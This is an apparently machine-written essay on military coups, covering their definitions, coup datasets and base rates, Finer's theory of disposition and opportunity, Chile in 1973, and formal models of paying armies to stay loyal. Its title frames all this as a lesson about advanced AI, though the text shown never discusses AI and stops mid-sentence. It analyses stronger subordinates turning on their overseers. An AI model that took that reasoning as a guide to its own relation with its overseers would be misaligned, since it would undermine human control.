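# Military coups: when armed forces turn on the governments they serve, and what this suggests about advanced AI

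## What a coup is, how often it happens, and why obedience needs explaining

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt, made openly and from inside the state, to remove the person who heads the government. Soldiers carry out most coups, though ministers and other officials sometimes start them. The study of coups is part of the field of civil-military relations, which deals with how governments control the forces that defend them. The field's central problem is that a force strong enough to defeat a country's enemies is usually strong enough to defeat the government that armed and trained it.

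In *The Man on Horseback*, the British political scientist Finer (1962) objected to treating an army's obedience as its natural condition. He thought that instead of asking why soldiers engage in politics, we should ask "why they ever do otherwise". He credited armed forces with three advantages over any civilian body: better organisation, a symbolic standing that stirs strong emotion, and a monopoly of arms. By organisation he meant central command, hierarchy, discipline, good internal communications and esprit de corps. Armies need these features to win wars, but the same features would help them occupy a capital. In his view, even a badly run army has a tighter structure than any civilian group.

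Armies had used these advantages often. When Finer wrote, soldiers had intervened in politics since 1918, usually violently, in 26 of the 46 states that had been independent for more than a century. Of the 15 states founded between 1945 and 1955, nine had already had a military coup. Yet in most countries, most years passed without an intervention. Finer thought this was mainly because armies lack an accepted right to rule and the skill to run a complicated society.

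### Coups and the events that resemble them

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the definition that researchers now use most. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military, or by other elites within the state apparatus, to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt need not involve violence, and it need not start with soldiers. In Senegal in 1962, for example, the prime minister, Mamadou Dia, made an attempt that failed because he could not win support throughout the army.

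Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. General Ne Win's overthrow of the Burmese government in March 1962 clearly succeeded, since it led to direct military rule. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed because the Soviet officials who deposed him kept him from power for only three days. Judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require knowing their intentions. After the Mauritanian coup of 2005, for example, the new rulers held elections and barred soldiers from standing in them, and it is hard to say whether they had failed to take power or had never meant to keep it.

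Several other events resemble coups without meeting the definition:

- In a plot, conspirators prepare but make no visible move. The Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000.
- In a mutiny, members of an armed service defy their superiors without trying to unseat the executive, as when Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor food rations.
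- In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office illegally seizes further power. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria by a lawful vote in 1962 and then reached for powers outside the constitution.
- In a revolution or popular uprising, the pressure comes from the population. Student protests and riots in South Korea in 1960 led to the resignation of President Syngman Rhee.

Distinguishing these events matters because one can lead to another. In *Mutiny in Africa, 1950–2018*, Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2020) found that mutinies rarely escalate into coups, but that coups are more likely in the years after a mutiny. Armies can also gain a lot through pressure alone. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Arturo Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup because Frondizi stayed in office. In March 1962 the armed forces removed him too, which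 met the definition of a coup.

### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne built their dataset by merging 14 earlier lists. After matching entries that plainly described the same event, they had 1,259 alleged coups between 1950 and 2006. They searched newspapers and historical records for each one and kept only 450. The rejected events included 171 of which they found no trace, 167 that never went beyond a plot or rumour, 153 episodes of insurgent fighting and 52 self-coups. Most of the rejected events had fitted the definitions of the scholars who first listed them. A further search of the press up to 2010 added seven cases, bringing the total to 457 attempts in 94 states, 227 of them successful.

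The largest registry is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois. Version 2.2.2 contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Without the conspiracies, the total is 880, far above any that Powell and Thyne have published.

Most of this gap comes from definitions, and little of it from the five additional years of coverage. The Cline Center (2022) defines a coup as an organised effort to remove a national government's executive suddenly and irregularly, or to displace its authority, and its list includes coups by rebels and dissidents as well as soldiers. The list also includes what the centre calls auto-coups, in which, as the University of Illinois explains, a chief executive uses illegal or extralegal means to take extraordinary powers or to disable the legislature or courts. The centre classifies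 the attack on the United States Capitol of 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup. Powell and Thyne's rules exclude auto-coups and crowds acting from outside the state.

The totals also change with research effort. Chansirik noted in *Documenting Coups D'état That Occurred After World War II* that an earlier version of the Cline dataset had 943 events for 1945 to 2019. Much of the growth since then comes from adding older events rather than recording new ones. In one recent revision, the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had examined and discarded, and in the next it added 47 from a third dataset, Colpus.

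*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, a list of coups, because no earlier global list recorded who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they related to the existing regime. These details matter for explaining motive, since a general who replaces one president with another has done something different from one who abolishes the presidency. Colpus shows about the same success rate as the other lists. Timoneda, who used Colpus to study the consequences of failed coups, reports that about half of all attempts since 1946 failed and that nearly three-quarters of attempts take place in dictatorships.

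Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compilers borrow from each other. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps another long-running list, checked its own against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added cases as a result. The lists may also miss the same events, since Powell and Thyne took 77% of their citations from the *New York Times*. They found no statistically significant clustering by region or year among unverifiable events, which is reassuring, but the test covered only events that somebody had already listed.

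The totals are still provisional. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger to their dataset, planned to code its outcome within the week, and announced larger updates that would bring "substantial revisions".

### The base rate

Powell and Thyne's updated list stood at 491 attempts for the years 1950 to 2023, of which 245 succeeded. Over the same period the world's states lived through more than 12,000 country-years, a country-year being one country observed for one year. Dividing the first number by the last gives a rate of about 4%, or one attempt for every 25 country-years, and a rate of about 2% for successful coups. (The true share of country-years with an attempt is a little lower, because some countries had several in one year.)

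Even a 4% annual risk accumulates. If the chance of an attempt is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in thirty years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰.

| Rate used | One year | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt, average 1950–2023 | 4% | 71% |
| Successful coup, average 1950–2023 | 2% | 45% |
| Any attempt, average 2011–2023 | 1.3% | 32% |

The last row comes from a rough calculation. The total number of attempts rose from 457 at the end of 2010 to 491 at the end of 2023. That is 34 attempts in 13 years across some 195 countries, assuming revisions to older cases did not matter much.

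The fall from 4% to 1.3% reflects a long decline. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with 12 successful coups in 1963 and again in 1966, then rose again briefly in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. A cluster of African coups since 2020 has interrupted the decline. Africa and the Americas together accounted for more than two-thirds of the attempts up to 2010, and Europe for under 3%.

None of these averages describes an actual country very well. Eleven countries account for 154 of the 491 attempts. Bolivia alone had 23 between 1950 and 1984, about two every three years, while South Africa has had none since 1950. This unevenness changes the thirty-year figure. If half of all countries faced an 8% risk each year and the other half faced none, the average would still be 4%, but the share of countries with at least one attempt in thirty years would be 46%, not 71%. The real distribution seems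 closer to this than to an even 4%. By 2010, 94 states had had at least one attempt, about half of the 190 to 199 states on the widest lists, although some states on those lists were young and had had little time for a coup.

So the base rate supports both halves of Finer's puzzle. In a typical year about 96 in 100 armies left their government alone, but over a generation a large minority moved against it at least once.

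### What the record of attempts leaves out

People choose to attempt coups, and plotters who fail can lose their careers, their freedom or their lives. Plotters therefore tend to act when they expect to win, so coups do not happen at random.

A standard model of the decision to attempt a coup uses three quantities: the chance of success *p*, the gain from success *B* and the loss from failure *C*. An attempt is worth making if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). When the gain and the loss are equal, the plotters need better than even odds.

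If plotters judged their chances correctly and moved only when the odds were better than even, their average success rate would be clearly above one half, since some of them would have had excellent odds. The rate is close to one half in every dataset, so either many plotters are too confident or many accept worse than even odds. The second explanation is plausible for officers who are already in danger. Idi Amin, for example, seized power in Uganda in 1971 while President Milton Obote was trying to remove him from his command. A man in that position also expects a loss from doing nothing. If that loss is *D*, the threshold drops to (*C* − *D*)/(*B* + *C*). If he expects to lose as much by waiting as by failing, any chance of success is worth taking.

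This selection makes the record hard to interpret in two ways. First, the success rate covers only the coups that plotters chose to attempt, so we cannot use it to predict how a coup would go in a country where nobody has tried. Suppose a ruler creates a palace guard that could defeat nine plots in ten. Officers who know this give up plotting, except for the rare group with friends in the guard, and that group wins. The country then has very few attempts and a high success rate, and anyone who judged the guard by that rate would wrongly conclude that it was useless. Something similar may explain the figures for 2003 to 2010, when attempts were few by earlier standards and 12 of 18 succeeded. Plotters may have become more selective, though with only 18 cases, chance is also a plausible explanation.

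The other problem is that some 96% of the data are years without a coup attempt, and a dataset of attempts records them all as zero, whatever the reason. The officers may have had no wish to rule, or they may have wanted to but judged that they would lose. The police may have arrested them first, or the government may have given in to their pressure, as Frondizi did in 1959. The Cline Center's list of 281 conspiracies captures a few of these hidden cases, but not reliably, because governments may invent plots to justify emergency rule or the arrest of rivals. Powell and Thyne left plots out partly for this reason.

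### Disposition, opportunity and capability gap

It helps to sort the possible causes of coups into three kinds, two of which use Finer's terms. *On Horseback for How Much Longer? (1994)*, a later essay on his book, recounts that he examined the military's disposition to intervene and its opportunities to do so.

Disposition covers the motives and mood that make officers want to act. It can come from grievance, ambition, fear for their own safety or a belief that the nation needs rescuing. The Nepalese police had a grievance, but they did not want a different prime minister.

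Opportunity covers circumstances outside the army that make intervention easier, such as a government with no public support or an office with no clear holder. In August 1961, for example, President Jânio Quadros of Brazil resigned. The armed forces had not caused the vacancy, but they used it to try to keep the vice-president from succeeding him.

The capability gap is the difference between what a subordinate could do by force and what its superior could do to stop it. Finer's three advantages describe such a gap, and he found it in practically every country with a modern army, so its size alone cannot explain why Bolivia and South Africa differ in how often they have coups. The gap also describes the army as a whole, while coups usually begin with a few people. Dia headed Senegal's government but could not get enough of the army to support him. A colonel with two battalions likewise cannot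 count on enough support until he knows what the other colonels will do.

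## What historical comparison shows: Finer and his successors

Finer thought that an army's lack of administrative skill matters more as a society grows more complicated. An army has its own supply system, engineers, communications and schools, so it may be better equipped than the civil service to govern a country of subsistence farmers, but not an industrial one. The Allies who occupied Germany after 1945 had to bring in many civilian administrators, even though the population was eager to cooperate. Military dictators also relied on civilians. In March 1961 soldiers held only 7 of the 16 cabinet posts in Iraq and 3 of the 14 in Pakistan.

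He gave more weight to the army's other weakness, its lack of an accepted right to rule. A government that rests only on superior force invites anyone with more force to replace it. Iraq, for example, had six coups between 1936 and 1941. Force is also an inefficient way to get obedience. Finer imagined a village schoolmaster who has to drag each child to class and so has no time left to teach, whereas one whose authority the children accept rarely needs to punish anyone. Military rulers therefore hurry to legitimize their rule, usually by holding a plebiscite or promising elections.

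These weaknesses explain why soldiers seldom rule openly for long. They explain less well why soldiers do not try to, or why they do not replace one civilian president with another, which takes little administrative skill. To explain this, Finer turned to soldiers' disposition and opportunity to intervene.

### Whether professional soldiers stay out of politics

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington had offered a simpler explanation in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He held that a professional officer has expertise, a sense of responsibility to the state and loyalty to his fellow officers. His work absorbs him, and he leaves politics to politicians. On this view, the surest protection against coups is to make the army as professional as possible.

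Finer objected that the German and Japanese officer corps were highly professional and had intervened anyway. Replying that they were not fully professional would make the claim true by definition, and it would then explain nothing.

He also argued that professionalism can give officers reasons to intervene. They may see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government in power. General Douglas MacArthur took this view in 1952, when he denied that soldiers owed their primary loyalty to those who "temporarily exercise the authority of the Executive Branch". Officers who separate the nation from its government can form their own idea of the national interest, and can then easily go on to impose it. Because of their expertise, they may also believe that only soldiers should decide the size, recruitment and equipment of the forces, an attitude Finer called military syndicalism.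 Men trained to fight foreigners also often resent policing their own citizens. In Turkey, disgust at such duties helped bring about General Gürsel's coup of May 1960.

Finer thinks soldiers are restrained by a separate belief in civil supremacy, meaning that the nation's responsible civilian leaders should decide its major policies. His British example is the Curragh incident of 1914. Cavalry officers in Ireland did not want to fight Ulster's opponents of Home Rule, and when their commander-in-chief unwisely gave them the chance to resign, most of them took it. Yet their leader, General Gough, told the War Office that he would have marched to Belfast if ordered to. He had a strong motive to disobey and commanded a brigade, but he still thought an order would bind him.

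A version of Finer's own objection to Huntington applies to this explanation. If our only evidence that officers accept civil supremacy is that they obey, we cannot use their acceptance to explain their obedience. We would need to know what they believed before a crisis.

Officers may also hold back because they fear that politics will split the army or that a failed coup will destroy it. In Costa Rica, José Figueres dissolved the army after leading a successful revolt in 1948 against a government that had tried to set aside an election.

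### Motives and injured pride

Nearly all coup-makers say they are acting in the national interest. Finer thought some of them were sincere, but he found that they meant different things by it. Egyptian officers invoked the national interest when they attacked their country's landed oligarchy, while Spanish and Portuguese officers invoked it when they defended theirs. Finer therefore looked for narrower interests behind these claims.

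Class is one motive for military intervention. Egypt opened its military academy to poorer recruits in 1936, and the officers who took over in 1952 broke the power of the old ruling class. But class cannot explain Venezuela, where the armed forces intervened in favour of the party Acción Democrática in 1945, against it in 1948 and in favour of it again in 1958. Regional loyalty mattered in Yugoslavia, where 161 of the 165 generals on active service in 1938 were Serbs and the army supported the crown against the Croats. Personal ambition mattered in Spain, which in 1931 had 21,000 officers, 690 of them generals, for about 200,000 men. Promotion was slow and pay was poor, and a change of government could open up better jobs.

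Later writers took up corporate interest more than any other motive. This is the interest officers share as members of a separate organisation, and it covers their budget, their control over promotions and discipline, and their position as the only legal armed force. In Guatemala in 1954, officers suspected President Arbenz of importing weapons for a workers' militia. When rebels invaded and he ordered the army to arm the militia, the officers refused and then demanded his resignation. In imperial Germany between 1871 and 1914, military pressure helped to force out two chancellors and four ministers. Finer attributed most of this to the army's defence of its autonomy rather than to a desire for power.

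In 1977, Eric Nordlinger made corporate interest central to his account of coups. *Substantivní teorie vojenského převratu* (Martinák, 2015), a Czech review of coup theories, reports that Nordlinger treated the army as an interest group with a corporate identity, which draws on its money, its autonomy and its exclusive right to defend the state by arms. Its commanders react sharply to any threat to their influence. Writers disagree about whether a large military budget makes coups more or less likely. Martinák suggests that whether the budget is rising or falling matters more than its size, because officers who are losing money have a grievance that well-paid officers do not.

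If civilians were the main threat to corporate interests, corporate motives should appear more often in coups against civilian governments than in coups against military ones. *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets* tested this on 229 military coups between 1946 and 1970 and found no statistically significant difference worldwide. Only the Asian coups gave the idea any real support. Nordlinger could still be right, since corporate motives could be equally common in both kinds of coup, but the result suggests that putting a general in the presidency does not remove corporate motives for a coup. In Syria, for example, General Shishakli's fellow officers overthrew his dictatorship in 1954, partly because he had purged the officer corps.

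Finer thought officers needed both a motive and a mood that turned it into a will to act, and that this mood often came from injured pride. The Egyptian army lost the war of 1948 in Palestine and blamed the king's court and the senior officers in Cairo. French officers blamed their politicians for the defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, and many were furious when the government withdrew them from Suez in 1956 after what they regarded as a victory. The pattern is plausible, but Finer admitted that evidence of mood was "entirely lacking in all but a handful of cases".

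### Opportunity

According to Finer, an army has an opportunity to intervene either when the government comes to depend on it more heavily or when the army becomes more popular while politicians lose respect.

Governments depend more on their armed forces during war and disorder at home. In 1923 the German government faced separatists in the Rhineland, left-wing risings in several regions and insubordinate troops in Bavaria. The army was the chancellor's only reliable support, and it governed under emergency powers for the next nine months. Dependence can also be less visible, as when a small group rules a hostile population and needs soldiers for protection. In July 1937 an American diplomat in Bolivia reported that President Toro had resigned "after army withdrew its support".

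The army's popularity helped General Ayub Khan take power in Pakistan in 1958. The public thought the army honest and efficient and despised the politicians, who did not resist because they knew almost nobody would back them.

Huntington later came closer to Finer on this point, arguing in 1968 that weak political institutions draw soldiers into politics. Where parties, courts and legislatures cannot settle disputes, each group uses whatever means it has, and soldiers have weapons. According to Martinák, Huntington also thought that an army recruited mainly from the middle classes tends to defend them, and so dislikes any attempt to shift power towards either an oligarchy or the poor.

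Finer then combined disposition with opportunity. Officers intervene when they have both and not when they have neither. Disposition without opportunity produces failed risings, such as Germany's Kapp Putsch of 1920. General Sanjurjo knew his 1932 revolt in Spain would fail, but felt honour-bound to try.

When officers have the opportunity to intervene but not the disposition, the results are less predictable. In Iraq in 1952, the regent made General Mahmud prime minister to restore order after riots. Mahmud did so and resigned two months later. Such officers may also be drawn into power reluctantly, which is how Pakistan's official history presented the coup of 1958.

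Later writers kept the distinction between motive and opportunity. Martinák (2016), in *Příčiny vojenského převratu*, describes how William Thompson recast it in the 1970s as a push from inside the armed forces and a pull from the political system they want to enter. Martinák adds that motives often have deep roots that a government can work on in advance, but opportunities tend to arise suddenly and no government can avoid them all.

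Finer's account risks circular reasoning, because he often described the opportunity after he knew the result. Concluding that plotters had no opportunity because they failed explains nothing. He classed the revolt of four French generals in Algeria in April 1961 as disposition without opportunity. But Reitsma and Benschop, in *Finers 'Man on Horseback' en het Franse leger in de Vierde Republiek*, question whether "the French army" is a useful unit of analysis. The soldiers who intervened in French politics in those years were mainly paratroopers, colonels in the army's administrative branch in Algeria, and specialists in psychological warfare. They were a small part of the army, though Algeria's European population supported them and they won over some senior generals. The generals of 1961 may have failed because most of the army did not share their disposition.

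One remedy is to treat the army's internal condition as a separate factor. Taylor's *Army and the Revolution 1917* divides opportunity into the structure of domestic politics and the structure of the army, and motive into corporate interest and organisational culture. Finer's principle of civil supremacy would fit under organisational culture. In Russia in 1917, the state's extreme weakness pulled the army into politics while the army itself was disintegrating.

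### How far soldiers go

A coup is only one form of what Finer called intervention. He distinguished four levels:

- Influence means persuading the government by argument, as any department of state may do.
- Pressure, or blackmail, means threatening it with a sanction, from mass resignation to a coup.
- Displacement means removing one set of civilian rulers in favour of another.
- Supplantment means replacing civilian government with military rule.

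At the first two levels officers can block a policy and leave the government in office, which later writers discuss as a tutelary veto.

Finer thought that a country's political culture, meaning the public's attachment to civilian institutions, limits how far its soldiers can intervene in politics. He judged this attachment by whether people agree on how power should change hands and who holds supreme authority, and whether they belong to strong parties, unions, churches and other associations.

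| Political culture | Finer's examples | Public response to military rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mature | Britain, United States, Scandinavia | Would not accept it as legitimate |
| Developed | Germany before Hitler, Japan between the wars, France | Would resist it |
| Low | Turkey, Argentina, Egypt, Pakistan | Divided and changeable |
| Minimal | Haiti, Paraguay, Congo | Too weakly organised to matter |

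Japan's experience suggests that a mature or developed political culture may do more to preserve the form of civilian government than to keep civilians in control. In February 1936 two infantry regiments and some guards units killed several senior statesmen and occupied the centre of Tokyo. No senior officer or politician joined them, and no crowds came out in support. The emperor insisted on their suppression, and they surrendered after four days. The army as a whole still gained, because power within it passed to a faction that preferred to control the civilian institutions from behind the scenes. By 1940 the political parties had dissolved and a committee dominated by the military made the final decisions. A failed coup can therefore precede a large transfer of power to the army.

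### Chile in 1973

Chile is a difficult case for Finer's scheme because its army had left elected governments in place for four decades. The country had strong parties and unions, and power changed hands through elections. In 1970 the head of the army, General René Schneider, said publicly that the army would accept whichever president the constitutional procedure produced. That October, plotters trying to keep the socialist Salvador Allende out of office attempted to kidnap Schneider and fatally wounded him. Allende became president anyway, and Schneider's successor, General Carlos Prats, held to the same principle.

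Over the next three years, Chilean officers developed most of the motives Finer had listed. Many saw Allende's Marxist programme as a danger to the nation. Inflation and shortages hurt the middle-class families from which many of them came. Officers also had corporate grievances, since armed groups were forming on the left and naval officers accused left-wing activists of organising among their sailors.

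The military's opportunity grew as well. Allende had won little more than a third of the vote, and his opponents controlled Congress. After a damaging strike by truck owners in 1972, he brought officers into his cabinet, which made him more dependent on them. In August 1973 the Chamber of Deputies accused his government of breaking the constitution and appealed to the military ministers to act.

Finer's scheme explains the timing less well. A tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in June 1973, and Prats put the revolt down. On 11 September the armed forces attacked the same palace and took power. Allende died that day, and the military ruled until 1990. The motives and the political crisis were much the same in both months, although the crisis had deepened by September. The plainest difference was who commanded the army. Prats had lost the support of his generals and resigned in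 August, and his replacement, General Augusto Pinochet, joined the coup. The army's long record of obedience seems to have depended heavily on who led it, and a scheme that treats the army as one actor cannot easily account for this.

Political culture does not reliably predict how far officers will go either. By Finer's theory, officers in a country with Chile's institutions should have gone no further than blackmail, but Chile's went straight to supplantment. Finer could answer that Chile's political culture had declined by 1973 because its parties no longer agreed on who held rightful authority. That may be true, but it helps predict a coup only if someone can measure the decline beforehand.

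### The choice of cases and the word of the victors

Finer drew most of the motives he gave for coups from armies that had intervened. He acknowledged that such armies explain themselves at length, while the many that stay loyal say little. But without the loyal armies, we cannot tell whether a motive makes a coup more likely. Suppose officers felt humiliated before 80 of 100 coups, and also in 1,600 of 2,000 years without a coup. The share is 80% in both groups, so humiliation would not help us predict a coup. Finer's cases show that injured pride can precede a coup, but not how often it occurs without one. Statistical studies try to fill this gap by including years without coups.

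Another weakness of Finer's evidence about motives is that much of it comes from the coup-makers. When General Miguel Primo de Rivera seized power in Spain in September 1923, he issued a manifesto complaining of unpunished murders, corruption, a falling currency and separatist propaganda. Finer accepted that there was some truth in these complaints, but thought the main reason for the coup, or at least for its timing, was to stop a parliamentary inquiry into the army's disastrous defeat in Morocco. In Pakistan, the official story was that Ayub Khan was reluctant to take power, but there was also a rival account in which he was the one pressing for it.

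These announcements probably distort some motives more than others. Officers have good reason to claim that they acted for the nation, so the claim is weak evidence that they did. They have much less reason to admit that they wanted to protect their budget or promotions, so such an admission deserves more weight, and counts of corporate grievances based on public statements are likely to be too low.

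## What formal models show: the bargain between a ruler and a stronger army

Finer sorted armies by whether they had a motive and an opportunity to intervene. But both come in degrees, and his scheme doesn't specify when a large reward makes up for a low chance of success. Formal models write the officers' decision as an equation, which shows how much each factor matters and what would have to change for an army to obey.

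### The price of obedience

The simplest model is a teaching version, which no particular author proposed. It adds two terms, *L* and *w*, to the standard comparison of what plotters could gain and lose. Let

- *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds,
- *R* the value of ruling,
- *C* the punishment for failure,
- *L* the cost the army attaches to ruling unlawfully, and
- *w* the value of what the army gets by obeying.

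A coup pays when

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *L* > *w*.

A government that wants obedience has to make *w* at least as large as the left-hand side. Besides pay, *w* includes promotion, influence over policy and the satisfaction of a respected career. For an officer who expects to lose his command, as Idi Amin did in 1971, *w* may be negative.

The table gives the price when ruling is worth 100. The punishment is 60 except in the last column.

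| Chance of success | Price if *L* = 0 | Price if *L* = 40 | Price if *L* = 0 and the punishment is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | −20 | −10 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 28 | 56 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

A negative price means that the army would obey even if it lost something by obeying. The price rises quickly with the army's chance of success. When the punishment is 60, each extra percentage point adds 1.6 to the price, because the army becomes more likely to win the prize and less likely to suffer the punishment.

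Punishment matters less as *p* approaches 1, because a government can only punish plotters who lose. Doubling the punishment reduces what the government must offer the army by 30 when the army has a 50% chance of success, by 12 when it has an 80% chance, and by nothing when success is certain. When success is certain, the army's obedience depends only on *L*, *w* and the true value of ruling. If the army has no objection to ruling unlawfully, *L* is 0 and the government must offer it as much as it could take by force. If *L* is 40, the government can offer 40 less.

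Finer's principle of civil supremacy, which General Gough accepted in 1914, enters the equation through *L*. *L* counts in full whether or not the coup succeeds, so it covers reluctance to rebel as well as reluctance to rule. If officers objected only to ruling, the term would be *pL*, which equals *L* when success is certain. *L* is very hard to observe, because an army can obey even if its officers do not accept civil supremacy.

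### Promises that soldiers don't believe

The teaching version covers a single decision, but officers also think about their future. Suppose a reform planned for next year would cut the army's chance of a successful coup from 0.8 to 0.5. With *L* at zero, obedience has to be worth 68 this year, but only 20 after the reform. The ruler may promise to keep providing 68, but after the reform the ruler could save 48 by breaking the promise, and the army would be too weak to enforce it. Officers who foresee this have a reason to strike before the reform. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise that would prevent a conflict fails because its maker will later gain by breaking it.

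*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) puts this problem at the centre of a model of new democracies. Earlier models of coups treated the army as a perfect agent of the rich, but this one gives soldiers interests of their own, which seems sensible. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in a review of the evidence on dictatorships, cite a count in which the military had a part in almost half of all leadership changes between 1946 and 2008.

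The model starts with a rich elite ruling a poorer majority, which would tax the elite if the country became a democracy. The elite can create an army to repress the majority, but the army may then seize power. If repression fails, a democratic government takes over and inherits the army. The army's only function in the basic model is repression, so the new government has no use for it and disbands it after one period. The soldiers then become ordinary workers.

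Before that happens, the soldiers can attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability *γ*. If they win, they rule for ever and keep all the tax revenue. If they lose, they forfeit the current period's wage and become ordinary workers in the next period, just as they would have done by staying loyal. To prevent the coup, the government has to pay each soldier at least

*β*/(1 − *β*) × *γ* × (*w*ᴹ − *a*).

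Here *w*ᴹ is a soldier's income in each period of military rule, *a* is what an ordinary worker gets in each period of democracy, and *β* is the weight people give to the next period compared with this one. By staying loyal, a soldier gives up a chance of gaining *w*ᴹ − *a* in every future period. Because he doesn't expect the government to keep paying him, he wants all his compensation now.

Suppose, for illustration, that *β* is 0.9, *w*ᴹ is 3, *a* is 1 and a coup has a one-half chance of success. Each soldier then needs a payment of 9. No government can raise more than 3 per soldier, which is what military rulers would get by taxing at the rate that brings in the most revenue, so the democratic government can't prevent the coup. If the soldiers could count on being paid for ever, 1.8 per period would be enough, and the government could easily afford it. The elite in this model can buy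 loyalty at this lower wage because it still needs the army for repression and so has a reason to keep paying.

With the same numbers, the new democracy can prevent a coup only if the coup's chance of success is one in six or less. Voters in the model always prefer to pay the army when they can afford to, and a coup destroys part of the country's output, so a believable promise would make both sides better off. Acemoglu and colleagues also let each side base its actions on everything that had happened before, to see whether reputation could replace a binding promise. The result was the same, because by the time the government breaks its promise, there is no army left to retaliate.

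Inequality makes the problem worse because it makes an ordinary worker's life less attractive to soldiers and military rule more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and stayed democratic, with its neighbours. Around 1950 Costa Rica had about 11 agricultural workers per farm, while El Salvador had 38 and Guatemala 48, which suggests that Costa Rica's land was more evenly distributed. This fits the theory, but three countries are too few to rule out other explanations. In the model, oil and minerals also make coups against new democracies more likely. They let the government offer soldiers more, but they increase the gains from a coup by more than the government can match.

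A foreign enemy has the opposite effect. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to a country that would be invaded if it disbanded its army. The government then has to keep its soldiers until the danger passes, so they can expect their pay to continue, even though they could not rely on a promise alone. In the numerical example, if the foreign threat has a one in ten chance of disappearing each period, the government can prevent coups with up to a 32% chance of success, compared with 17% in the basic model.

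### How much ruling is worth

These results depend on the assumption that a military dictatorship never ends. Real ones usually don't last long. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) report in *Military Rule* that military regimes survive for less time than democracies or other autocracies. They define a military regime as one in which a group of officers can restrain the leader. Such regimes also lose their leaders more often than other autocracies, and other officers carry out most of the removals. This instability is surprising because these governments control the country's weapons and come from organisations built on obedience.

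If officers expect their rule to be short, *R* is smaller and the government can pay them less to stay loyal. Suppose the dictatorship in the example had a one in four chance of falling in each period, after which the soldiers would become ordinary workers. The payment needed to prevent a coup would drop from 9 to about 2.8, which the government could just afford. Whether the democracy survives could therefore depend on how long its soldiers expect to hold power after a coup.

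But officers can still profit from a short period of rule. Geddes and colleagues note that military regimes facing an economic crisis or active popular opposition often negotiate a return to the barracks, and officers who leave on agreed terms may keep much of what they gained. A general who makes himself president runs a high risk of losing the post, but his colleagues may benefit when he does. *R* could therefore be small for the president and still large for the officer corps.

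Officers can also try to stay in power longer by building a party. About 60% of dictators who took power by armed force later created a civilian party or allied themselves with an existing one, according to Geddes and colleagues, and regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one. The party may not explain the whole difference, because secure rulers are probably better able to build one. Still, a plotter who knows these figures might reasonably expect to do better than average. Others may overestimate how well they will do, as some plotters seem to overestimate their chances of success. The decision to attempt a coup depends on the value officers expect from ruling, which may be well above what they get.

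### Weak armies and demanding armies

A government that can't pay its army enough to keep it obedient can try to reduce the amount required by keeping the army weak, which lowers *p*. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) models governments that know a strong army may later turn on them. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) summarises the model's result: severe conflict over public spending can prevent a ruler from credibly promising soldiers enough to keep an army of the best size loyal. The ruler then chooses a smaller army, which avoids a coup but leaves the country less able to defend itself.

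McMahon and Slantchev object that no coups happen in this model, so it can't explain real ones. That's a fair criticism, but the model may help to explain the years without coups. Some 96% of country-years pass without an attempt, in some cases perhaps because the government has chosen an army too weak to try. Such a record would look like successful civilian control, although the country would be less secure as a result of the weaker army.

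Some rulers can't choose a weak army because they depend on soldiers to stay in power. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, examines dictators who face mass, organised and potentially violent opposition that only the army can defeat. The army uses this position to demand concessions, and the bargaining creates the danger of a coup. In his model, military intervention is most likely when the threat from the masses is intermediate.

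A dictator who has little to fear from the population can manage without a powerful army, so the soldiers have little to bargain with. One who faces a very large threat has to give the soldiers most of what they want, so they gain little by taking power. Between these extremes, the army is strong enough to make serious demands and the dictator still has some reason to refuse. Svolik reports that data from many countries support the prediction that military intervention peaks in this middle range. This is stronger evidence for the model than a straight-line relationship would be, because fewer theories predict a peak in the middle.

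The model also has to explain why the two sides sometimes fail to reach a deal. According to McMahon and Slantchev, Svolik's explanation is that the army can't see everything the government does and may conclude that the ruler has broken the agreement. They doubt that this happens often, since military budgets and rules are hard to hide and officers usually help to write them. Other things may be harder for officers to check, such as whether the ruler is quietly preparing to replace them.

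### Whether a serious threat makes an army dangerous

A government's protectors could also overthrow it. Political scientists call this central problem of civil-military relations the guardianship dilemma. Many writers have concluded that serious threats make coups more likely, because they oblige governments to build up their armies. McMahon and Slantchev think this is largely mistaken, because an army that seizes power also has to defeat the enemy, and it may not want to rule a country that is about to lose a war.

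In their model, a ruler decides how much to spend on the army, and a general then decides whether to attempt a coup. After that, whoever is in power faces a threat from outside the government, which could be a foreign army or a rebellion at home. If the army's fighting strength is *s*, a coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1), and the army defeats a threat of size *T* with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). The general values ruling at 1 and defeat at 0. He also loses something by attempting a coup, whether or not it succeeds, much like *L* in the teaching version.

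In the paper's numerical example, the general gets a payoff of 0.25 from the existing order, and staging a coup reduces his payoff by 0.3. If the army's strength is 4, a coup has an 80% chance of success. The general's expected payoffs are then as follows:

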